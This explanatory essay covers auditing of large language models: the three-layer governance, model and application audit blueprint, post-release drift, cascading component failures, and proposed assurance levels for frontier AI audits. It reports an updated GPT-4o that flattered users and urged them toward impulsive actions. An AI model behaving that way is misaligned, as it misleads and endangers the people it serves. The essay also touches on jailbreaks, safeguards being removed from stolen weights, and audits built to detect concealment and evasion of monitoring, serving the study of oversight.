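# Auditing large language models in layers, and whether to validate them once or continually

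## What it means to audit and to validate a language model

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text a user supplies. Chatbots, coding assistants and customer service tools run on such models, and auditing is one way for the people who depend on them to find out whether they work well and safely enough. Auditing has a long history in financial accounting and worker safety, but its use on AI systems became a field of study only in 2014, according to *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023). An auditor can examine the company behind a language model, the model itself or a product that runs on it, either once, every year or continually. Researchers disagree about how often is enough, and the disagreement depends partly on what a test result describes.

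### The model and the system in use

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a language model into stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples. This gradually adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units act on one another. In fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the weights further by giving the model good answers to imitate, or by letting it produce its own answers and rewarding the better ones. The developer can then freeze the weights, after which the model learns nothing lasting from the questions people ask it.

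Most people use a language model as part of a larger software system. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before every conversation, filters block harmful requests and answers, and tools let the model fetch recent web pages, run code or operate other programs. People use the finished product through a website or an app, and other businesses connect their own software to it through an application programming interface (API). Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The company that trains a model is its developer, and a company that uses it in a product or service is a deployer. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, while a bank that builds a helpdesk on OpenAI's model is only a deployer.

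The boundary between a model and a system is not settled. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that they use the two terms ambiguously and inconsistently. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the weights) and its architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Courts and regulators already have to draw this line. A Chinese court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material, but did not blame the underlying model because it found that components of the application had elicited the material. Italy's data protection authority faced the opposite problem in 2023, when it banned ChatGPT over the personal data used in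 training. It let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures, although the data may still have been embedded in the model.

An audit result for a model may not hold for the product that uses it. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, argue that audits centred on the model miss risks that arise when components interact with each other and with the setting where the system is used. They scanned 4,259 documents and found 58 that treat the integration of the whole system as a core part of the audit. These counts come from a wide search and do not show what share of all audits do this. Aerospace engineers have long treated such checks as central, but in AI the practice is still new and fragmented.

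### Evaluation, validation, monitoring and audit

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to summarise patients' records for the doctor who takes over their care. Staff run it on 500 old records and count the summaries that leave out a change of medication. This is an evaluation, which is a test or batch of tests that yields a result. The result is an estimate because a language model can respond differently to the same input.

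Validation means checking that a system does its intended job acceptably well for a stated use. An evaluation alone cannot establish this, because ten omissions in 500 summaries might be tolerable if a nurse compares every summary with the record, but intolerable if nobody does. Engineers separate validation from verification, which checks that a system meets its written specification. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) also separates them, grouping validation with defining a system's purpose and putting verification under its own heading. The hospital's chatbot could pass verification and fail validation if every summary kept to the specified 200 words but omitted the drug changes, because nobody had included them in the specification.

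Monitoring is measurement after release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, use the word for any kind of measurement, continuous or not, once a system is in at least partial working operation. They sort it into six categories:

- functionality: does the system still work as intended?
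- operations: does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure?
- human factors: is it transparent to the people who use it, and are its outputs good?
- security: can it withstand attack and misuse?
- compliance: does it follow the relevant rules?
- large-scale impacts: what does it do to people more widely?

In the hospital, monitoring might mean logging how often doctors correct a summary. Validation also requires someone to compare that log with what the hospital needs.

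An audit is broader than any of these. Mökander and colleagues define it as a systematic and independent process of obtaining and evaluating evidence about the actions or properties of a system, organisation or process, and of communicating the outcome to the people concerned. Evaluations are part of an audit. *Audit Cards* (2025) treats an evaluation as the assessment that the auditor runs on the model, from designing the test to running it and publishing the results. But an auditor also gathers evidence that no test produces, such as who in the company may stop a release, and can check whether the deployer's monitoring exists and works. The hospital can evaluate, validate and monitor its chatbot without an auditor. An audit adds independence from the people who built or bought the chatbot, and a report to those who rely on it.

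Not everyone uses the words this way, and some of the alternative definitions imply a view about timing. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for examinations of the technology and "assurance" for the combined examination of technology and process, partly because "audit" suggests episodic inspections after a failure or under outside pressure. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) instead describe auditing as continuous statistical monitoring for violations of set constraints, a definition that a yearly audit would hardly meet. The neutral sense, which leaves the timing open, is more useful for comparing the positions.

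### Who audits, against what, and when

An audit can be internal, conducted by a company unit that reports directly to the board, or external, conducted by an independent third party. According to Mökander and colleagues, internal auditors know the company's processes but may collude with the coworkers they examine, and managers can ignore findings that threaten the business if no outsider holds them accountable. External auditors are more credible but usually have less access. Mökander and colleagues conclude that language models require external audits, but that these work only if the developer cooperates, since it holds most of the expertise and controls what the auditor may see.

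A compliance audit compares a system or a company with a fixed standard. New York City's Local Law 144, for instance, requires independent audits of companies that use AI to inform employment decisions. In a risk audit, the auditor instead asks open-ended questions about how the system works and what could go wrong. Mökander and colleagues argued in 2023 that compliance audits alone could not give adequate assurance for language models, because standards had yet to emerge and because one model serves too many purposes for any sector's rules to fit. The EU's AI Act has since supplied some standards, but the second reason still holds.

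Even when an audit measures a system against a fixed standard, people can disagree about which standard to use. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica compared false positive rates, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool had marked as high risk, and found that the rate was higher for Black defendants. The tool's developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. The two sides reached opposite verdicts on the same data because they used different definitions of fairness.

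Audits also differ in timing. *Ex ante* audits take place before release, when auditors can help prevent harm, and *ex post* audits take place after release, when they can observe it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out that the EU AI Act calls for both, since providers of high-risk systems must assess them for conformity before putting them on the market, and continuous monitoring and market surveillance follow. Mökander and colleagues further divide *ex post* audits into snapshots, which happen once or at regular intervals, and continuous audits, which track performance over time. They hold that language models need some continuous auditing, partly because some models keep learning from new data. They concede in a footnote that a model with fixed weights does not, so this reason alone would not justify auditing such a model continuously.

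### What can change after a test

A test result describes a particular model, in particular software, with particular inputs, on a particular date, and any of the four can change. Drift is the general word for a change over time in a system's behaviour, inputs or surroundings that can make earlier test results wrong.

A model can change while its name stays the same. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), GPT-4o had by then received five major updates in about a year, each involving new fine-tuning. A test report on "GPT-4o" therefore described only one of several sets of weights, a problem that freezing the weights would have prevented.

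The software around a model can change while its weights stay the same. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, April 2026) traces complaints about Claude Code, a programming assistant, to three changes in the product. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept discarding the record of earlier reasoning in some sessions, and added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of answers. Later tests without that line showed that it had lowered two models' scores on one evaluation by 3%. The API was unaffected, so an auditor who tested the same models through it would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

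Users can change what they ask a model even when no engineer changes the model. OpenAI wrote in the same account that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. A validation that covered only homework and office work would not have covered this new use.

A model's answers can also become wrong because the world changes. On 3 January 2026 the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. When *Wired* asked ChatGPT about it some hours later, the chatbot denied that it had happened, which would have been correct a week earlier. The model's training data ended in September 2024. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked the same question two days later and got the right answer, because this time the system searched the web. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026)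 attributes the error to inconsistent decisions about when to search, since nobody was likely to have retrained the model in two days. The software around a model can therefore make up for outdated weights, though in this case it did so unreliably.

Machine learning has a standard notation for changes in the users and in the world, in which *X* stands for the inputs and *Y* for the correct outputs. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes feature drift, in which the distribution of inputs *P*(*X*) changes, from concept drift, in which *P*(*Y* | *X*) changes, so that the same input now calls for a different output. The turn to personal advice is an example of feature drift, and the Maduro question is an example of concept drift. Feature drift may be harmless, but concept drift usually makes performance worse, and it is harder to detect because the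 monitor often has no record of the correct answer. The notation comes from models that predict a definite label, and it fits less well where a question has many acceptable answers.

Freezing a model's weights prevents only the first kind of change. A deployer can prevent the second by also freezing the prompt, filters and tools, but then can't repair or improve them. The users and the world can still change. Whether the remaining changes are large or frequent enough to matter has to be measured, and the answer may differ between a spelling corrector and a tool that advises patients.

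### Four views on when to check

Supporters of one-time validation would test a system before release and retest it only after the developer or deployer declares a material change, meaning one large enough that nobody should keep relying on the earlier finding without review. Supporters of scheduled audits would repeat the audit at fixed intervals, such as every year, with each audit describing the system at a single moment. Supporters of continual validation would monitor the system throughout its use and run new tests whenever something relevant changes. Sceptics doubt that more auditing, on any schedule, improves safety.

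## The three-layer design: company, model and application

The reference point for layered audits of language models is a blueprint that Jakob Mökander, Jonas Schuett, Hannah Rose Kirk and Luciano Floridi published in 2023. It consists of a governance audit of the developer, a model audit of the trained model before release, and application audits of the products that use it. The three audits draw on how IT auditors inspect a company's software processes, computer scientists test models, and certification bodies check consumer goods before sale. Mökander and colleagues hold that each audit finds problems the others miss, so auditors must pass their findings from one layer to the next. They base this on earlier work on auditing and did not try the procedure on a real company.

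### Seven claims and their reasons

The design rests on seven claims about what an audit of a language model needs.

1. Compliance checks alone are unlikely to give adequate assurance, since no single sector's rules fit a general-purpose model.
2. Outsiders must conduct the audits. Fast-growing capabilities and strong competition give a company extra reasons to ignore warnings from its own staff.
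3. Developers and auditors must collaborate. An auditor can expose harms without the developer's help, but cannot give assurance without it.
4. Auditors must examine both the organisation and the technology. Problems with the source of training data are easiest to fix at the developer, while other problems appear only in a particular product.
5. Technical auditing methods need significant changes, because auditors developed them for systems with one function in a known setting, such as analysing radiology images or detecting corporate fraud.
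6. Model audits have a key role. Developers know little about how others will use their models, so the companies that build on a model need a reliable account of its limits.
7. Some auditing must continue after release, because language models display emergent capabilities (abilities that appear as models grow and that nobody predicted) and because some models keep learning from new data.

The seventh claim bears most directly on timing, and the two reasons given for it are continued learning and emergent capabilities. Continued learning does not apply to a model with frozen weights. Emergent capabilities are a better reason, but a limited one, because a frozen model's abilities are already in its weights and more thorough testing before release could in principle find them. Testers do miss things that users later discover, but a second round of tests a year later might catch those too.

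The paper gives a stronger reason in its discussion of products. A product and its surroundings change each other over time, so the relationship between the product's purpose and its effects on people may also change. This applies equally whether the underlying model is frozen or keeps learning. The argument supports continuous auditing of products more than of models, and Mökander and colleagues accordingly put the continuous part of their design in the application layer.

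### What auditors examine at each layer

| | Governance audit | Model audit | Application audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The developer's procedures, incentives and responsibilities | The trained model's abilities and limits | A product's purpose and its effects |
| Timing | Before others adapt the model | After initial training, before release | Before release and continuously afterwards |
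| Access level | Highest: staff, premises, records and training data | Middle: the model, its training data and training methods | Lowest: outputs, public information and sometimes input data |
| Evidence | A report on weaknesses and a record of development | Test results and a list of known limits | Legal findings, impact assessments and output logs |
| Readers | Managers and directors; extracts for regulators and deployers | The developer's engineers and companies that build on the model | The deployer, the developer and, at least in summary, the public |

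A governance auditor reviews how the developer manages quality and risk, because in-house specialists may overlook flaws in work they believe in. The auditor also creates an audit trail, a chronological record of what the developer meant the model to do, what data went into it, and how staff trained and tested it. Developers can supply some of this through datasheets, which describe training data, and model cards, which summarise a model's uses and limits. Finally, the auditor maps who is responsible for what. Mökander and colleagues give the example of commercial software that classified people's gender from photographs. After researchers showed that it was less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men, the companies quickly improved it. The quick repair suggests that the flaw had persisted because of poor risk management, not because the companies didn't know how to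 fix it.

A good procedure on paper does not prove that a safeguard works. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), governance assurance "can become disconnected from technical reality", and a well-designed oversight process may still fail under commercial pressure. Technical audits are also limited. An audit of a company's defences can show whether the company would detect a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards), but not how often jailbreaks succeed.

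The model auditor has to test something that has no single purpose. One approach is to examine properties that do not depend on use, such as the completeness of the training data, though this is expensive for very large datasets. The auditor can also test the model on many possible uses and combine the results, giving some more weight than others. Mökander and colleagues expect this to work better for judging performance. They recommend testing characteristics that relate to a known social or ethical risk, carry over predictably into products, and are measurable with existing tools. They offer four examples:

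- performance: how well does the model do on a wide range of tasks?
- robustness: how does it cope with unexpected or hostile prompts, and with people unlike those in its training data?
- information security: how hard is it to extract training data, such as names and social security numbers?
- truthfulness: how often does it state falsehoods, and how bad are the worst ones?

The benchmarks that the paper names for these tests are now dated. GLUE and its harder successor SuperGLUE measured performance, AdvGLUE measured resistance to hostile prompts, and TruthfulQA posed 817 questions from 38 subject areas. Critics were already complaining in 2023 that models soon matched non-expert humans on such benchmarks, which left little room for comparison. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, still lists TruthfulQA as one of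 eight public resources for evaluation. An auditor can replace the old benchmarks without changing the design. But a high score on a general test of truthfulness would not show that a model is truthful about medicine.

Model audits cover only characteristics that can be measured, so they leave out some important risks. What counts as unjust discrimination, for instance, depends on the setting and the jurisdiction. A model auditor can find biased training data, but usually cannot tell whether the model will treat job applicants or patients unfairly.

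The application auditor's work has two parts. In the functionality audit, the auditor checks that the product's purpose is lawful and ethical, and that it falls within the uses the developer intended for the model. The quality of the model is irrelevant if the purpose is unlawful. In the impact audit, the auditor examines how the outputs affect different groups of users and the environment, regardless of the product's purpose. Before release, the auditor can run the product in a sandbox, a controlled imitation of its real setting. After release, the auditor can review outputs periodically or use a program that raises an alarm when outputs cross set limits. Interviews with users can reveal harms that no automated check would detect.

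### A hospital assistant, from one layer to the next

Suppose a hospital receives several hundred messages a day through its patient portal. A patient writes that she has had a cough since she started some new tablets, and asks whether to stop taking them. A software assistant retrieves her medication list and her latest clinic note, and passes them with the question to a language model, which drafts a reply. A nurse corrects the draft and sends it. The hospital is the deployer. The developer runs the model on its own servers, and the assistant reaches it through an API.

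Hospitals have tried assistants like this. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. Most used simulated or de-identified messages. The live pilots ran mainly inside Epic, an electronic health record system, and often used GPT-4. Clinicians in the pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always edited those they did use. The drafts were longer than the clinicians' own replies and did not consistently save time, though many clinicians felt less burdened. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that adoption in earlier studies was 20%, and that only 5% of the language model applications in the medical literature had been evaluated with real patient data.

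The audits of the imagined assistant begin with the developer. The governance auditor finds that the developer allows medical use only where a clinician checks every output, and that a named team handles incident reports from customers. The auditor puts both facts into an extract for deployers. The model auditor then finds that the model answers general health questions well but makes more mistakes in Spanish and tends to accept false assumptions in a question. The model auditor's report goes to the hospital and to the developer's engineers, who may retrain the model.

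The application auditor starts from both documents. Because the developer's terms depend on clinical review, the auditor tests whether a draft can be sent without a nurse's approval. The auditor also asks what the hospital has done about the weakness in Spanish, which need not harm anyone if bilingual staff answer Spanish messages. The auditor then checks the application against health and privacy law. Finally, clinicians judge the drafts that the assistant writes for a set of old messages.

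Once the assistant is in use, the hospital stores each draft beside the reply the nurse sent. Suppose after three months these logs show nurses repeatedly adding advice to seek urgent care, mostly for older patients who describe their symptoms briefly. The hospital changes its system prompt and sends the finding to the developer, which adds the weakness to the model card and tries to fix it in the next version. At the next governance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer has a procedure for using such reports and followed it in this case.

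One organisation need not do all three audits. A governance auditor has to understand companies, a model auditor machine learning, and the hospital's application auditor medicine. Mökander and colleagues suggest that where regulators already test medical devices, the application audit could become part of that testing.

### Who notices when the developer updates the model?

Six months after the hospital's launch, the developer updates the hosted model. The name stays the same, as it did when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, but the new version gives shorter and more agreeable answers. The model audit covered only the old weights. Mökander and colleagues place that audit before release and set no rule for repeating it after an update, even though they expect developers to keep redesigning their models. They do recognise that it is unclear when to require an audit of open-source models, which people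 continually retrain and upload again.

A governance auditor can establish that the developer has promised to announce its updates, but this does not show that a particular update was harmless. The nurses may notice that the drafts read differently, and the logs may contain more corrections. But an application auditor who sees only outputs may be unable to tell whether the cause is the developer's update, the hospital's prompt or a change in the patients' questions. If the new model drops an important warning from one reply in a thousand, it could take weeks for anyone to notice.

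A more basic gap in the design is that it doesn't require continuous checks for every product. Mökander and colleagues want governance and model audits to be obligatory for every developer, but recommend using application audits, which include the continuous checks, "more selectively". A product not selected for an application audit would have none of the monitoring that the seventh claim calls for, so its developer could update the model without any auditor looking at the result.

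Chaturvedi and colleagues treat such changes as normal for these systems, and warn that a system may have changed a week after a regulator inspects it. The review cites this as a reason for accountability throughout a system's life, but does not measure how often the changes matter.

Pinacho-Davidson (2026), in *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity*, responds by moving most of the work to the application. The approach borrows from zero trust, the cybersecurity principle of not assuming that any component is trustworthy. Pinacho-Davidson argues that developers largely regulate themselves, and that outsiders cannot properly examine them and can examine their models only in part. At the application layer, harms are observable and local institutions can respond to them.

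The proposed procedure has two stages. In the black-box stage, automated tools such as Garak and Promptfoo hold hostile conversations with the model, and the auditor grades each problem by how much harm it could do and how hard it was to provoke. A dangerous answer to an ordinary question is graded as worse than one that took an elaborate trick to elicit. In the grey-box stage, the auditor uses knowledge of the organisation, its users and its rules to turn these general grades into estimates of risk. Every relevant reply would also come with a digitally signed report on the sources and components behind it. Oversight would be continuous because model updates, new documents and changed settings can alter behaviour.

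With these reports, the hospital could compare drafts from before and after the update without the developer's permission. But every other deployer would have to discover the same flaw separately, and none of them could repair the model. Mökander and colleagues had already called the idea of auditing only applications a false dichotomy, because the developer remains responsible for foreseeable risks at the stages it controls. Pinacho-Davidson describes the framework as pragmatic and does not reject future oversight of developers, but reports no field test of the framework.

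A smaller fix is possible within the blueprint. Governance auditors could require the developer to log every change to a hosted model and warn deployers before it takes effect. After a material change, model auditors would repeat the relevant parts of their audit, and they would check models that change often more frequently. The hospital could rerun its old messages on the new version before any patient received a reply from it.

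### Limits that the blueprint's designers concede

Mökander and colleagues admit that some of the qualities an auditor should measure are contested. This makes it hard to establish a metric's construct validity, the extent to which it captures what it is supposed to capture. A truthful reply to the patient with the cough might list every known side effect of her tablets, or only the likely ones so that she understands the advice. A metric that rewards completeness would score the first reply higher even if it left her confused. Another problem is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Mökander and colleagues still recommend practical definitions, and point out that courts settle disputes about truth every day even though philosophers disagree about what truth is.

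They also leave open whether the auditor should be a private firm paid by the developer, a government agency, an industry body, a non-profit or an international organisation. Each has drawbacks. A private firm needs to stay on good terms with its clients, which threatens its independence, while a government agency might be slow. They warn that until such institutions exist, outsiders will find it hard to verify a company's claim that its system has been audited, and that the claim itself may do harm.

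Other risks cannot be fixed by changing the technology. If the hospital's assistant works well, the hospital may employ fewer people to answer messages. An auditor could not report this as a defect, because the assistant would be working as intended. Mökander and colleagues make the same point about translators and copywriters, and leave such problems to social and political reform. Deliberate misuse is difficult for another reason. An attacker needs to find only one weakness, so defenders have to guard against all of them.

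### Failures that cascade between components

Another criticism concerns the interactions between components. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use "cascade" to describe how effects accumulate as components pass data and instructions to one another. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late-night work, and a separate AI service classifies the case as a crisis. The company's server then passes a crisis plan to the language model, which writes a therapeutic response. A remark about momentary stress has become a high-priority case with a formal report, even if no component malfunctioned.

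Something similar could happen in the hospital. The assistant retrieves a medication list that is a week out of date. The model gives sound advice about the tablets on that list, and a safety filter deletes a sentence about urgent symptoms because it resembles a diagnosis. The busy nurse sees a fluent reply and sends it. This could happen even if the model had passed its audit and the filter had passed its own tests.

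If four components each worked correctly in 99% of cases and failed independently, all four would work together in about 96% of cases. Neumann and Singh object that components often do not behave independently. One can amplify, weaken or cancel the effect of another, and some run only under certain conditions, so nobody can work out the behaviour of the whole by multiplying the results for the parts. They expect the problem to grow with AI agents, which choose their tools as they work and may assemble a different chain for each task.

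Responsibility is also divided. The developer sees the model, the hospital sees its own prompts and records, and usually nobody sees the whole chain. Neumann and Singh accept that an application audit may detect the bad outcome, but say it often can't reveal the cause. Their criticism therefore applies more to explaining and repairing failures than to noticing them, although a test of the whole product can also miss a rare combination.

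*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) also criticizes audits that focus on individual components, and describes how to measure the effect. Testers would insert information known to be correct at each stage, to separate the errors a stage inherits from those it introduces. In the hospital, they could give the model a medication list that a pharmacist had checked and see whether the reply was still wrong. The paper leaves this measurement to future work. Neumann and Singh likewise argue from examples and earlier research, so they show that a gap is plausible, but not how often it causes harm.

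The three-layer design partly addresses connections. In their review of audits of system integration, Davis and colleagues associate each layer with a different kind of connection: the model audit with the link between training data and model, the application audit with the link between a product and its surroundings, and the governance audit with links between whole systems, because that audit covers who may obtain the model and how. However, mostly reports and logs pass between the layers, and the design does not require anyone to follow one patient's message from the portal to the final reply. An auditor who did so would need the hospital's records of every retrieval, prompt and filter decision, which is more access than Mökander and colleagues consider necessary for an application audit.

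### Use of the blueprint since 2023

Other researchers have extended and rearranged the blueprint. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) applies the same three layers to systems that produce images, audio or code, and omits truthfulness from its example characteristics. *Auditing and Monitoring Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* recommends four layers for medical AI and describes auditing as an ongoing process.

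Chaturvedi and colleagues also use four layers: the model's origins, the application's logic, human oversight, and governance with redress for those harmed. They criticize the 2023 design for leaving out cybersecurity and the differences between sectors, and for not relating its audits to current laws. Their separate layer for human oversight would suit the hospital, where the nurse's review is the main safeguard. They found that authors in the studies they reviewed often invoke human oversight without stating who reviews the output, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule it.

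None of these works reports a complete audit of one developer, its model and a product that uses it. Davis and colleagues write that the version for generative AI audits such systems with three sub-audits, but that version only proposes a procedure and gives no results from using it. Parts of the scheme are in use. Mökander and colleagues noted in 2023 that companies had begun to evaluate their models and to hire people to attack those models, though not always in a structured or transparent way. Testing is also scarce in the wider literature. Chaturvedi and colleagues rated only 28 of the 122 studies they reviewed as high quality, and found that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring them. None of the works compares three connected audits with three separate ones, or with a single thorough audit of the product.

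## How much evidence an audit needs

An auditor needs evidence from outside the imagined hospital, such as the developer's release records, to explain why its nurses have begun to correct more drafts. The strength of an audit's conclusion depends on access to such evidence, and large AI developers keep much of it private.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit, given what the auditor saw and did. The proposal covers companies whose general-purpose models are at most a year behind the best, and focuses on models whose weights the developer keeps private. Several coauthors work at organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have experience of shallow audits and a professional interest in deeper ones.

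### Outputs, internals and people

Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to a model and read its outputs, as a customer can through an API. A developer can add things that customers rarely get, such as several saved versions of the model, its chain of thought (the text of its intermediate reasoning), or a way to turn off the filters. White-box access also covers the model's weights and activations (the signals that pass through the network as it runs), and may include permission to retrain the model. Grey-box access falls between the two.

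Outputs alone can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, but they are weak evidence that it is not. If a model refuses a thousand requests for help with a cyberattack, its safeguards have withstood those prompts, but the model may still have the knowledge, and a thief who copied the weights could remove the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to test versions without safeguards, which show how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed.

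Sample size limits what an audit can show, even about ordinary use. If a model fails on none of 1,000 randomly drawn requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, because a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a service that handles a million requests a day would fail about 3,000 times daily. This calculation does not apply to attacks, because attackers do not choose their requests at random.

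Auditors also need evidence about the company, including incident reports, minutes and records of who approved a release. Documents are of little use without someone to explain them. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies. He says that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none, and that auditors primarily need access to people.

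### The four assurance levels

Each level includes the access granted at the levels below it.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years for the lead auditor | Continuous |
| Access to systems | Black-box, with several model versions and filters on or off | Grey-box, with samples of logs, some training data and records of computing power | White-box for all models, with training data and detailed logs | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure |
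| Access to the company | Organisation chart, written statements, a few key staff | Safety documents, decision and incident records, staff in several departments | Any system, decision or relevant employee | Several independent teams, with inspections at short notice |
| Methods | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited attacks on safeguards | Repeats of some company tests; extensive attacks; comparison of paper rules with practice | Automated monitoring; study of model internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware checks; surprise inspections; rewards for whistleblowers; attacks on the verification tools |
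| Example conclusion | Three weeks of API tests found no sign of reliable help with new cyberattacks | The company's ability tests gave the same results again, and staff followed the release procedure | Records of computing power rule out a hidden training run above an agreed size | The company kept to limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to cheat |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policy | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; basic security failures | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs |
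| Cannot detect | Abilities that need skilled prompting; undisclosed systems; any concealment | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Collusion; compromised monitoring or hardware | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |
| Readiness, as judged in January 2026 | Achievable | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

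Suppose a company tells its auditor that it is training only one large model. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts the statement. At AAL-2, the auditor compares it with records of how the company allocated its computing power, but could miss a run missing from those records. At AAL-3, the auditor accounts for all the computing power, so a large hidden run would show up as a gap. At AAL-4, the auditor also checks whether anyone has tampered with the chips that produce the figures.

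AAL-1 and AAL-2 are mainly designed to catch mistakes, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 are also meant to catch lies. Brundage and colleagues concede that someone who expected the company to exploit every chance to cheat would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high. They took the idea of AAL-4 partly from arms control, and suggest that it could one day be used to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. Because cost rises with the level, for now they recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

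AAL-2 includes a check that would have helped with the GPT-4o updates. The auditor computes a statistical signature of the audited model and checks the model customers are using against it, so that the old audit result isn't applied to a new model swapped in without notice.

An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor, so a high level does not mean that the company is safe. An AAL-3 conclusion is supposed to be "highly likely to be true", but the definitions give no error rates. Without those or a track record, the levels only rank audits by the evidence behind them.

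### The forecast dates by December 2026

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users at the end of 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits.

The forecast for AAL-2 has partly come true. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including unedited chains of thought. The companies also gave METR private information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

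In a later, deeper engagement with a single company, METR placed evaluators inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their combined effort at about two and a half full-time posts. The evaluators held about fifteen interviews, studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use, and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

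The engagement's length, interviews and internal data fit the description of AAL-2. But METR was measuring the speed of research, whereas an AAL-2 audit would also examine safeguards and release decisions. At least one company has therefore given auditors much of the access that AAL-2 requires, a few months later than forecast.

Other reviews in the same months had much less evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report when writing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". A review without any access to the model does not meet the description of AAL-1, however good its reasoning.

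The industry as a whole looks unlikely to reach AAL-3 by early 2027. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access like an employee's, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people. This arrangement could become the long engagement that AAL-3 requires, but it is recent and covers one company. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, have promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The promise is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the work. It is too early to judge the forecast for AAL-4.

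Longer engagements may also make auditors less independent. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay for AAL-3 audits, but money is only part of the problem. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that seating auditors among employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

### Mistaking a part for the whole

An auditor might find that a company's public chatbot reliably refuses to write malware, and conclude that the company poses little risk of cyberattacks. Even if the finding is correct, the conclusion could be wrong, because engineers inside the company might use a version without the same safeguards. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole system or organisation from a test of one part, or from a simplified picture of it.

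They describe four ways in which it happens:

- Portfolio blindness: the auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved model and overlooks the company's previews, custom versions and research models.
- Configuration drift: the weights stay the same, but a new prompt, filter or tool changes the product after the test, as happened with Claude Code.
- Unsafe combinations: parts that are safe alone become unsafe together, for instance when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat gains tools and works through a long task.
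- Mismatched security: the public API is well defended, while the servers that store the weights are not.

Theft of a model's weights can make an otherwise good audit irrelevant, because the thief gets the weights without the filters. At least two frontier developers have lost research secrets to theft.

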